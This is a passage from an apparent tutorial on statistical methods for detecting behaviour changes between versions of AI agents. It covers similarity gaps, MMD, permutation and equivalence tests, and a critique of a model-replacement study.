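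The sampled-task interval also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from the class in question. Developers more often write tasks by hand or keep those that are easy to reset and score. Yagubyan used simulated tools, one system prompt and one temperature, and notes that real tools might make agents less consistent. The reported interval does not include the uncertainty from any of these choices. A developer with logs of real requests can do better by drawing tasks from them at random, or by sampling each type of request separately and weighting the types by how often users send them.

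Runs from a single afternoon may also share conditions that later runs don't, such as server load or an unannounced update by the provider. To check for this, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* compares two runs of an unchanged agent set-up on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 percentage points. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation, regardless of their own intervals.

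## Testing a difference against the agent's natural variation

A fixed cutoff for cross-version similarity can flag tasks on which the agent hasn't changed. In the invented data, flagging every task below .75 picks out tasks 7, 9 and 10, which have values of .58, .52 and .70. But an unchanged agent would also fall below .75 on tasks 7 and 10, where W is only .60 and .70, so only task 9 shows a drop worth investigating.

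The rule also misses changes on tasks where the agent is steady. If X on task 8 fell from .97 to .80 while W stayed at .97, the agent would pass, although its runs on that task used to be almost identical. Raising the limit to .90 would catch this change, but it would also flag six of the ten tasks in the original data.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken anything, must move from "binary sameness" to methods that allow for variability. The similarity gap, D, allows for variability on each task separately.

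### Running the reference version twice

A sound comparison needs a second set of runs from the reference version:

1. Run both versions several times on each task. Alternate between them in random order, and reset calendars and other tools before each run.
2. On another day, run the reference version the same number of times again.
3. Score all pairs with the same code and the same judge, and don't tell the judge which version produced which run.
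4. On each task, compute D between the two versions from the first session.
5. Compute D between the reference version's two sessions in the same way, as if the second session came from a new version.

Step 5 shows how large the gaps get when nobody has deliberately changed the agent. When Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replace an agent's model in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, they also rerun the agent unchanged.

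Alternating the versions matters because conditions change over time. If all the reference runs take place on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, an overnight change in a search service will look like a change in the agent. When the runs alternate, both versions face roughly the same conditions.

The separate session matters because a provider may change what it serves under the same model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months, 11,600 times each, and recorded the label OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the server configuration. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and the most common label accounted for only 7% to 19% of responses. This was also true of names with a fixed date, which developers often treat as permanent. The study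 examined labels rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show how many of these configurations act differently.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an unmodified model's behaviour scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Some of that variation may be sampling noise, since two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points.

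### Why both versions' variation counts

Using only the reference version's similarity for W, instead of the average of both versions, can hide a real change. Suppose the agent's runs differ only in whether they read Dana's calendar, and two runs score 1 if they agree on this and 0 if they don't. The reference version reads the calendar half the time, so two of its runs agree with probability .50. After an update, the agent reads the calendar every time, so its runs always agree. A run from the reference version and a run from the updated version agree half the time, so X is also .50.

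Subtracting X from the reference version's own similarity gives .50 − .50 = 0, as if the update had done nothing. Averaging both versions' own similarities gives W = (.50 + 1)/2 = .75, so the gap is .75 − .50 = .25. The reverse update, from always reading the calendar to reading it half the time, also gives a gap of .25.

The average also makes D less noisy. If one run double-books Dana, it lowers both its own version's similarity and the cross-version similarity, and most of the effect disappears in the subtraction. In the model behind Hoeffding's formula, where each run adds its own contribution to every pair it belongs to, these contributions cancel exactly if the versions behave alike. With $K$ runs per version, a pair variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between pairs that share a run, the variance of the gap on an unchanged task is:

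$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \sigma^2(1-2\rho)\left[\frac{1}{K(K-1)} + \frac{1}{K^2}\right]$$

With the values assumed earlier for the example (five runs, a standard deviation of .10 and a correlation of .25), D has a standard deviation of about .02. The gaps of .00 to .03 on nine of the ten tasks are therefore about what chance would produce, while the gap of .28 on task 9 is far outside that range.

### The gap as a distance between distributions

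Statisticians have studied this kind of comparison under two names. The energy distance takes the average distance between observations from different groups, doubles it, and subtracts the average distance within each group. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does the same with similarities. Let $a$ and $a'$ be independent runs of one version, $b$ and $b'$ independent runs of the other, and $s$ the similarity score:

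$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[s(a,a')] + E[s(b,b')] - 2E[s(a,b)] = 2(W-X) = 2D$$

If distance is measured as one minus similarity, the energy distance is also 2D. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that the two approaches are equivalent when the distance meets a condition called negative type. When this condition holds, the true gap can't be negative.

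Set overlap is safe in this respect because it can be derived through a transformation that preserves the matching condition for similarities (Gardner, Duncan and colleagues, 2015, *On the Definiteness of Earth Mover's Distance*). Edit distance fails the condition whenever there is more than one possible action, according to *Rational Kernels* (2019). A counter-example in *On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (2010) translates easily into agent runs if each letter stands for an action. The reference version takes path abc or bad, equally often, and the new version takes dab, adc or bcd, equally often. The two versions never take the same path, yet the average edit similarity is .42 within versions and .44 between them, so the true gap is about −.03.

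This example is contrived, and edit similarity is still useful for comparing versions. But a gap of zero on an edit-based score doesn't prove that two versions behave identically. Even a score that meets the condition can fail to detect a change if it doesn't measure the relevant detail. For example, set overlap stays the same when only the order of actions changes.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is the best-known use of this statistic on language models. It tests whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models serve the models Meta released. A company might save money by quantizing a model, or storing its numbers less precisely, but this can change the model's output.

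Their test collects replies to the same prompts from the original model and from the company's service, then estimates the MMD. It compares only replies to the same prompt, as D compares only runs of the same task. The similarity score counts the positions where two replies have the same token. To get a p-value, the test repeatedly draws two samples from the original model and counts how often their MMD is at least as large as the observed one. If extra samples are too expensive, it can instead shuffle the existing replies between the two groups.

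In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test's median power (the share of trials in which it detected a difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Power varied greatly between models. The test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B 79% of the time, but of Llama-3.1 8B 8% of the time. When Gao and colleagues compared different models, the test detected every swap except for some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

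The choice of similarity score strongly affected how often the test detected a change. A version based on edit distance detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B only 16% of the time. It calculated similarity as $e$ to the power of minus the edit distance, so two texts ten edits apart had a similarity of .00005, and nearly all pairs of long texts looked equally dissimilar. The edit similarity used for agents has a different formula, so this result doesn't count against it.

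Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's models. Each test had at most about a 1% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. This is strong evidence that the outputs differed, but it doesn't show that they were worse. On a coding task, differences in accuracy were only moderately related to the MMD.

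*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results with the method. The test's power to detect quantization of a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected from a test that cannot detect the change. This is compatible with the earlier results, given how much power varied between models. The paper also found large MMD values between instances of the same model, which it attributed to differences in serving software, and it concludes that such tests cannot be fully trusted. The outputs may really have differed, but a developer checking whether someone swapped the model would still draw the wrong conclusion. Running the reference version in separate sessions would reveal some of these differences.

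### The paired test on ten tasks

To test the mean gap in the invented data, treat the ten values of D as ten observations. Their mean is .04. The squared deviations sum to .0648, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{.0648/9}$, or .085, and the standard error is .085/√10 = .027. The 95% interval is:

$$.04 \pm 2.262 \times .027 = -.021 \text{ to } .101$$

The interval includes zero, and the matching p-value is about .17.

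This is a paired test because it subtracts X from W on each task before measuring the spread. Without pairing, the standard error would combine those of the two means, .0375 for W and .0493 for X, to give $\sqrt{.0375^2 + .0493^2}$, or .062. That would be correct if W and X came from unrelated sets of tasks, but here they have a correlation of .84, because a task that leaves the agent a lot of choice lowers both. Subtraction removes this shared variation. Checking whether the separate confidence intervals for W and X overlap also ignores the pairing, so a developer shouldn't compare them that way.

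Leaving out task 9, which has by far the largest change, lowers the mean gap to .013 but makes the result statistically significant. The interval becomes .006 to .021, which excludes zero.

This happens because task 9 inflates the standard error as well as the mean. If one gap $g$ is much larger than the other $n-1$, the mean and the standard error are both roughly $g/n$. Their ratio therefore approaches 1 as $g$ grows, but with ten tasks it must exceed 2.262 for the interval to exclude zero. In the example, the ratio is 1.49, and it would fall to 1.28 if the gap on task 9 were .48 instead of .28. A bigger change in behaviour would then give weaker evidence of a change in the mean.

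The wide interval is reasonable for a claim about tasks in general, since another sample of ten might contain no tasks like task 9, or three of them. Dropping task 9 would hide the change the developer most needs to find. It is better to test the mean and also look for individual tasks that have changed.

### Rank, sign and permutation tests

Some tests are less sensitive to a single large gap. The sign test, for example, uses only the direction of each gap. Eight of the ten gaps are positive, and the other two are zero and excluded from the test. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, the probability that all eight would point the same way would be 2/256, or .008.

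The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the gaps by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The gap on task 9 gets the highest rank whether it is .28 or .04. With no negative gaps, the p-value is again .008.

These tests give a different result from the paired t-test because they measure how regularly the gaps are positive, while the t-test measures their average size. Most of the evidence for regularity comes from gaps of .01 to .03. A small error that affects every task could produce them, such as counting a run's similarity with itself in W. A difference in conditions could also have produced them if the developer hadn't alternated the versions. If the gaps between the reference version's first and second sessions are also about .01 on most tasks, the small gaps are weak evidence about the update.

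A permutation test uses the individual runs. If the update changed nothing on a task, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, so every division of the ten runs into two groups of five was equally likely, a property called exchangeability. The test computes D for every division, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a D at least as large as the observed one.

There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten. For simplicity, suppose every pair of runs on task 9 scores .80 if the runs come from the same version and .52 if they don't. The divisions then give only three different results:

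| Runs exchanged between the versions | Divisions | W | X | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all five | 2 | .80 | .52 | .28 |
| One or four | 50 | .69 | .61 | .08 |
| Two or three | 200 | .63 | .65 | −.02 |

Exchanging all five runs only swaps the names of the versions, so it leaves D unchanged. Two of the 252 divisions match the observed gap, so the p-value is 2/252, or .008. The average of all 252 values of D is exactly zero, but most are slightly negative and a few are strongly positive.

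Chance gaps generally have this lopsided pattern when the similarity score meets the condition above. The Wilcoxon test assumes that chance gaps are symmetric around zero, so its p-value is only approximate here. If the agent hasn't changed, the lopsidedness makes eight positive gaps and no negative ones even less likely than the sign test implies.

To test all ten tasks together, the developer shuffles the labels separately within each task and recomputes the mean gap. Shuffling across tasks would mix runs that differ for reasons unrelated to the version. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) uses the same idea with models in place of tasks, shuffling its condition labels 10,000 times within each model.

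With ten tasks, there are far too many combinations to try them all, so the test uses a random selection. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this is valid at any sample size if the observed value counts as one of the shuffles. If $b$ of $B$ random shuffles give a mean gap at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is:

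$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The example's table of averages isn't enough to compute this p-value, but with the noise assumed earlier it would be well below .01. The t-test gave .17 because it allowed for a different choice of tasks. The permutation test keeps the ten tasks fixed and tests whether the agent's behaviour changed on any of them, so it gives much stronger evidence for a narrower claim.

| Test | p-value | What it assumes | What a low p-value suggests |
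|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | .17 | Independent tasks; a roughly normal mean | The average gap on similar tasks is above zero |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | .008 | Independent tasks; symmetric chance gaps | Gaps on similar tasks tend to be positive |
| Sign test | .008 | Independent tasks; chance gaps equally likely to be positive or negative | Most similar tasks have a positive gap |
| Permutation within tasks | Well below .01, given the assumed noise | Exchangeable runs on each unchanged task | The agent changed on at least one of these tasks |

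Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than normality, but an evaluator can still break it. If all the reference runs come first, a change in server load or in a website makes the two groups of runs differ even though the agent is the same. The test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it shuffles observations between two groups. Shuffling can't correct for runs collected under different conditions, so the reference and new runs have to alternate as they are collected.

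### Finding the tasks that changed

An overall test doesn't show which tasks changed, and an overall average may not move even when some did. In *Beyond the Mean*, an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy on 2,000 exam questions by only 1.6 points. Over half the questions were so easy or so hard that the models' scores could barely vary. Among the rest, accuracy reliably improved on 34% and reliably declined on 28%, based on ten answers per question from each model. Comparing only one answer per question from each model would have missed 42% of the changed questions and flagged 25% of the unchanged ones.

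Testing every task separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - .95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With ten tasks, a p-value must be no higher than .005 to count as significant.

Task 9 can't reach that limit with five runs per version, because the smallest possible p-value is .008, even if the two versions have nothing in common. A sixth run of each version raises the number of divisions to 924 and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 2/924, or .002. The test could then identify task 9 if the runs still separate as clearly.

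The Holm correction is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/10, the next with .05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It makes no difference on task 9, because the smallest p-value still has to be .005 or lower.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $.05k/10$, and flags every task up to that rank. If task 9 is the only one with a low p-value, its p-value must still be .005 or lower. If two tasks both had p-values of .008, the method would flag both, since the limit at rank 2 is .010. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* uses this correction when it tests many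 behaviours for a link with one outcome. The method suits a developer who wants a list of tasks to inspect and can tolerate a few unchanged ones among them.

The maximum-statistic method can identify task 9 with only five runs. It shuffles the labels on all ten tasks at once, records the largest gap on any task, and repeats this thousands of times. It then flags a task if its real gap exceeds 95% of those maximums. Shuffling produces a gap of at least .28 on task 9 about 0.8% of the time. If the other tasks almost never reach .28 by chance, the corrected p-value stays close to .008, well under .05.

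The method works here because it compares the sizes of the gaps, whereas Bonferroni uses only the p-values. But the most erratic task can set the limit for all the others. If shuffling task 7 often produced gaps of .30, the gap on task 9 would no longer stand out. A small but real change on a very steady task would also be easy to miss. The developer should therefore decide before looking at the results whether to use raw gaps or gaps divided by their usual variation.

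Another option is to treat task 9 as a suspicion and test it again with new runs. The second test involves only one task, so it needs no correction, and five new runs per version are enough to reach a p-value of .008. The new gap will probably be smaller, because task 9 stood out partly by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a preliminary test across seven traits that found no change in the overall score but a drop of about 18 percentage points in self-interest. A second test of self-interest, with newly written questions, found a drop of 12 points. The preliminary estimate was so imprecise that the two results are compatible, but a smaller second estimate is typical.

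### Checking the test with known cases

An evaluator can check the procedure on cases where they already know whether the agent has changed. A negative control compares a version with itself, so any detected change is a false alarm. In a positive control, the developer deliberately alters the agent, and the procedure should detect a change from the reference version.

As a negative control, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sampled each of 40 model set-ups twice and computed a 95% interval for the difference between the two samples on each of three question sets. The interval wrongly excluded zero for two set-ups on self-interest, one on acceptance of human oversight and none on harmful requests. Two out of 40 is the expected 5%, but a procedure with a 10% false-alarm rate would produce two or fewer false alarms about 22% of the time. The three sets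 together are stronger evidence against a 10% rate, which would rarely produce three or fewer false alarms in 120 checks.

In *Model Equality Testing*, the false-alarm rate for models compared with themselves was 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, generated new text from the same models with different random seeds, and their test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. These checks cover random sampling but not a change of server or day, so the reference version needs a separate session.

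A developer who reruns the reference version once on ten tasks gets only ten negative controls. That is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, but the rerun can still reveal large problems. If three of the ten tasks show a significant change between the two sessions, something other than the agent is probably affecting the results.

Positive controls should resemble the changes that worry the developer. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) alters an agent's instructions, tools, model or context and checks whether the test suite detects the change. For the office agent, a developer could delete the instruction to check calendars, remove the address book or substitute a smaller model. A test that detects a completely different model may still miss a deleted instruction, so at least one alteration should be about as small as the smallest change that matters.

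Testing models altered to different degrees gives more information than testing a single alteration. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the fine-tuning. The test detected a change even in the Llama version closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for versions further from the original.

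*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also used graded changes, which revealed a serious gap in one of its tests. The study took a model that can reason before it answers and trained versions of it on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. With reasoning on, it detected no change in self-interest until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same versions became steadily less aligned, by 15 points at a harmful share of 50% and by 30 points at 75%. A developer who ran the positive control in only one of these modes would misjudge what the test can detect in the other. The controls therefore need to use the same settings as the deployed agent, with a separate check for each setting that users can change.

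### Agent, tools, tasks or judge

A significant gap shows that the scores differ by more than natural variation would explain, but not that the agent caused the difference. Alternating the versions rules out many other causes, but a developer often has to compare today's runs with traces saved months ago.

The judge model is one possible cause of a difference. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run in May 2026 and repeated in June with the same procedure and the same dated GPT-4o model as judge. The main score averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May and was exactly 0 in all eight repetitions in June. The paper describes a silent update to the judge as the only plausible explanation. The results clearly changed, but eight exact zeros could also come from a technical fault, such as software that no longer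 read the judge's replies correctly. The paper reports a permutation p-value below .0001, but a two-sided test with eight repetitions in each month can't go below 2/12,870, or about .00016. This error makes no practical difference.

To check for such a change, the developer can give the judge the saved traces again. The traces are fixed, so any systematic difference between the old and new scores comes from the judge or the scoring software. The developer should also score some traces twice on the same day to see how much the judge varies by chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the judge gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies on a second reading, and accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. That judge sorted short replies into a few categories, so one that compares long traces may well be less consistent.

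The same approach works for the other possible causes. Each check keeps everything fixed except one part of the measurement:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Score the saved traces again | The same traces get different scores |
| Tools | Repeat the saved tool calls from the same starting state | The same calls return different results |
| Tasks | Compare the saved requests, files and dates with the current ones | The inputs differ |
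| Model provider | Run the old configuration again with unchanged tools and tasks | The old configuration no longer behaves as it did |
| Update | Alternate runs of the old and new configurations | The versions differ under the same conditions |

A task can change even if nobody edits it. "Book half an hour with Dana next week" refers to different dates in March and April, and the April week may contain a public holiday. An agent that sensibly avoids the holiday would seem to have changed its behaviour. Simulated tools with a fixed clock prevent this.

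Several causes can also act at once. Suppose the developer finds that the judge now scores the old traces .05 lower on average. Subtracting .05 from the change in X would be risky, because the judge may have become stricter about only some kinds of difference. It is safer to score all the old and new traces again with one judge and then recompute W, X and D on every task.

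## Deciding between changed, unchanged and undecided

The paired t-test on the ten tasks gave a p-value of .17, so it did not detect a change in the mean gap. This does not show that the update left the agent's behaviour unchanged. A p-value of .17 means only that chance could plausibly have produced a mean gap this large, and chance can produce larger gaps in smaller studies. If a high p-value counted as proof of no change, an update would be easier to get approved if it were tested on fewer tasks.

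Altman and Bland (1995) pointed out in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that medical researchers make the same mistake with clinical trials. Their 2004 paper, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, gives the example of a trial that had found removal of the adenoids ineffective against repeated ear infections. The trial's 95% interval still allowed for an 18-point reduction in risk.

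A significant result can mislead too. With thousands of tasks, a mean gap of .002 could have a tiny p-value even though no user would notice it. To judge whether an agent has meaningfully changed, the developer has to decide how large a difference would matter.

### Two one-sided tests

The equivalence margin is the largest difference between versions that would still be too small to matter, and it is fixed in advance. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least this margin, and it shows equivalence only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A small or noisy study therefore fails to show equivalence instead of passing by default.

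The standard method comes from drug regulation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined how to decide whether two formulations of a drug, such as a brand-name product and a generic, reach the bloodstream to the same extent. For a margin $\delta$ and a mean gap $\bar{D}$ with standard error SE, the method computes two statistics:

$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\bar{D}+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\delta-\bar{D}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

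The first test checks whether the true gap is above −δ, and the second checks whether it is below δ. With ten tasks, both t statistics must exceed 1.833 to be significant at the 5% level. In the example, the mean gap is .04 and its standard error is .0268. With a margin of δ = .05, the statistics are 3.35 and 0.37, so the first test passes but the second fails (p = .36).

A 90% confidence interval gives the same decision. The versions count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. Here it is:

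$$.04 \pm 1.833 \times .0268 = -.009 \text{ to } .089$$

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error. The true gap can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most about 5%.

The interval extends past .05, so the developer can't call the agent unchanged. But most of it lies below .05, so the developer can't say that the mean gap exceeds the margin either. The verdict is undecided. The test was very unlikely to end in "unchanged", because the interval extends .049 on either side of the mean gap. It would have fitted inside the margin only if the mean gap had been within .001 of zero. Schuirmann argues that tests should behave this way, since an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

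For the similarity gap, the upper test is almost always the only one that matters. With a score such as set overlap, the true gap can't be negative, so there is no need to rule out a gap below −.05. For a success rate or a compliance rate, changes in both directions matter.

Before this method caught on, drug companies often tested for a difference and, if they found none, checked that the study would probably have detected one as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this approach can count against a study for being precise. Suppose the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, you would conclude under the older approach that the drugs are equivalent. With a standard error of 2, you wouldn't, because the difference is now significant. The two one-sided tests correctly give the opposite result in both cases, because the true difference is likely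 to be well inside the margin when the standard error is 2 but might really be 20 when it is 6.

### The possible verdicts

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) provides real examples of every position the interval can take. It compares the accuracy of models from two public collections, whose creators trained models repeatedly under different settings. Each run is one training of a model rather than an agent's attempt at a task, but the test works the same way. The margin in these examples is .01, or one percentage point of accuracy.

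| Position of the 90% interval | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the margin, includes zero | −.008 to .008 | Unchanged |
| Inside the margin, excludes zero | .003 to .005 | Unchanged for practical purposes: the difference is detectable but too small to matter |
| Entirely beyond the margin | .074 to .123 | Changed |
| Crosses the margin, excludes zero | .0067 to .0101 | Undecided: there is a difference, but it may be too small to matter |
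| Crosses the margin, includes zero | −.013 to .094 | Undecided |

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, applies the same three verdicts to success rates with a margin of 3 percentage points.

The interval in the fourth row misses the margin by .0001, which is why Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval and the margin along with the verdict. The comparison in the first row had ten matched pairs of runs. When they repeated the test on every possible set of two pairs, only 4% of the sets showed equivalence. The settings were the same each time, so an "undecided" verdict often reflects the size of a study more than the things it compares.

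The office agent's tasks illustrate three of these verdicts. The mean gap over all ten tasks is undecided. Without task 9, the mean gap is .013, with a 90% interval from .007 to .020, so the difference is detectable but well inside the margin. Task 9 has changed, with a gap of .28. Under the noise assumed earlier, the standard error of that gap would be about .05 even if none of the noise cancelled when X is subtracted from W, so the interval would start near .19.

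### A test of replaced models

The experiment by Kang and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a margin. They tested whether an agent behaves the same when its developer replaces the model but keeps the instructions and memory. Their agent had a persona document describing it as a compliance-minded office assistant, and a memory of three occasions when it had refused to cut corners. They ran it on three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

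The 96 test items came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions in regulated fields. They cover one scenario from each of 12 fields, presented under every combination of four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or a claim that the rule is pointless) and two sets of instructions. In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose among several options in the scenario and faced pushback on its choice. A judge model rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked the final choice against a list of acceptable ones.

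Each of the three models ran under four conditions. The baseline used the persona and memory. The reload condition repeated the baseline in a fresh session, to measure natural variation. Another condition removed the persona and memory, and the last added a note that the agent's identity had not changed. With 96 items and five runs per item in each condition, this made 5,760 runs.

In the baseline, Gemma complied with policy in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The table gives the differences in percentage points. The 90% intervals are approximate: they were calculated by narrowing the published 95% intervals, assuming normally distributed estimates.

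| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | 3-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 | 1.0 to 5.6 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 | 0.3 to 4.7 | Undecided | Undecided |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 2.9 | Unchanged | Undecided |
| GLM, reloaded | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 | −2.9 to 1.9 | Unchanged | Undecided |
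| Gemma, reloaded | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 | −2.2 to 0.6 | Unchanged | Undecided |
| DeepSeek, reloaded | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 | −2.3 to 2.7 | Unchanged | Undecided |

Kang and colleagues flag a drift when its 95% interval excludes zero and the drift is larger than the difference between baseline and reload. They report drift in the first two pairs and conclude that the agent's identity survived the switch between GLM and DeepSeek. But under this rule, a pair passes whenever the study fails to detect a difference, so all three pairs would probably have passed if the study had tested 20 items instead of 96.

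The interval for GLM and DeepSeek extends to 3.5 points, so it includes a drift as large as the 3.3 points flagged for GLM and Gemma. The pair narrowly passes an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. However, the published interval is asymmetric, and narrowing its upper half separately puts the 90% limit at 3.05 points, which fails. The study also didn't set a 3-point margin in advance. With a 2-point margin, the data can't show that each model is equivalent even to itself.

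Kang and colleagues also describe the 0.7-point drift as within natural variation, although it is larger than the reload difference observed for either model (0.5 and 0.2). The drift falls within the reload intervals, but DeepSeek's interval also contains the 2.5-point drift between Gemma and DeepSeek. These intervals are wide mainly because the study is small, so they are a poor measure of how much the agent varies.

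Several other features of the study make its verdicts less certain:

- It made no correction for multiple comparisons. The interval for Gemma and DeepSeek starts at 0.1, so it would include zero after a correction for just the three pairs, and the interval for GLM and Gemma would start very close to zero.
- The 96 items are variations on 12 scenarios, with eight items for each, and the published intervals may not allow for this grouping.
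- The judge couldn't classify 13 to 20 of GLM's 480 final answers in each condition, and the analysis left them out. If all of those in the baseline were violations, GLM's compliance rate would fall by 2.5 to 4 points, far more than the 0.7-point drift.
- Two models can have the same compliance rate and break different rules. GLM violated policy in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%, but these averages don't show whether the violations came from the same items.

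The evidence that Gemma complied more often than GLM is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for the Gemma–DeepSeek drift is weak. Whether GLM and DeepSeek are interchangeable remains undecided. The evidence that preservation depends on the pair of models is also weak, because the difference between the GLM–Gemma and GLM–DeepSeek drifts is, apart from rounding, the Gemma–DeepSeek drift, whose interval barely excludes zero.

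The results on stated commitment are much clearer. Every model scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run, with averages between 4.90 and 4.98. All the models would easily be classed as unchanged in an equivalence test on this score, because their averages are so close to the maximum. Kang and colleagues rightly warn developers not to rely on what an agent says it will do, and acknowledge that a more demanding question might have shown differences between the models.

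The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points (interval 3.3 to 8.7). Kang and colleagues call the effect negligible for the other two models, but DeepSeek's interval runs from −2.1 to 4.8, so a substantial effect is still possible. The note about the agent's identity had no detectable effect on any model.

Equivalence tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons if a developer reports a separate verdict on each of ten updates, as Knopov and Shvai explain. A single claim that all ten updates are equivalent needs no correction, because all ten tests have to pass to support it.

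### Setting the margin

A developer can't base the margin on natural variation simply by taking the difference between two sessions of the reference version. With more runs, the two sessions' averages get closer together, so the margin would shrink towards zero as the study improved.

Basing the margin on the spread of individual scores creates a different problem, because a more erratic agent gets a wider margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) cites a common rule of thumb that half a standard deviation is a meaningful difference, which would have given a margin of .44 on its five-point rating scale. If the standard deviation of the listeners' ratings had been twice as large, the rule would have allowed a difference of almost a whole point. The paper used a stricter margin of .25, and its 90% interval of .002 to .229 fell within it.

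Natural variation is more useful as a lower limit on the margin. If an unchanged agent's compliance rate really moves by 2 points from day to day, a 1-point margin will often lead to rejecting unchanged agents.

The margin should depend mainly on consequences. Schuirmann wanted it set by experts in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!" Knopov and Shvai define it as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their case study, they compared a standard training method with a more complicated one and used a margin of .01, because a smaller gain would not have justified the extra work. For an agent that makes 10,000 compliance decisions a month, a 3-point margin means accepting up to 300 more violations a month. Most people responsible for the agent could judge whether 3 points is too many when the margin is expressed as a number of violations.

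A margin on the similarity gap is harder to judge. Take again the score that records only whether two runs agree on reading Dana's calendar. If the reference version reads it with probability $p$ and the new version with probability $q$, the definitions of W and X give:

$$D = \frac{p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2}{2} - \big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The gap is the square of the change in behaviour, so a margin that looks strict can allow a large change. A margin of .05 allows a change of $\sqrt{.05}$, or .22, so an agent that always used to read the calendar could skip it in 22% of runs and still pass. Limiting the change to 5 percentage points requires a margin of .0025.

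Broader scores make the margin even looser. With set overlap and the four actions used earlier, skipping the calendar lowers the similarity of two runs only from 1 to .75. The gap is then a quarter as large, and the agent could skip the calendar in 45% of runs with a margin of .05. A developer can avoid this by setting the margin on the behaviour itself, such as the share of runs in which the agent reads the calendar. The developer can also make the smallest unacceptable change to the reference version, measure the resulting gap, and set the margin below it.

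However evaluators choose the margin, they have to set it before seeing the results. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) preregistered a margin of .02 for how much a judge model's agreement with human essay graders could change between versions. None of the five version changes was shown to stay within that margin. In four of them, the 90% interval excluded zero, which shows that agreement changed but not that it changed by more than .02.

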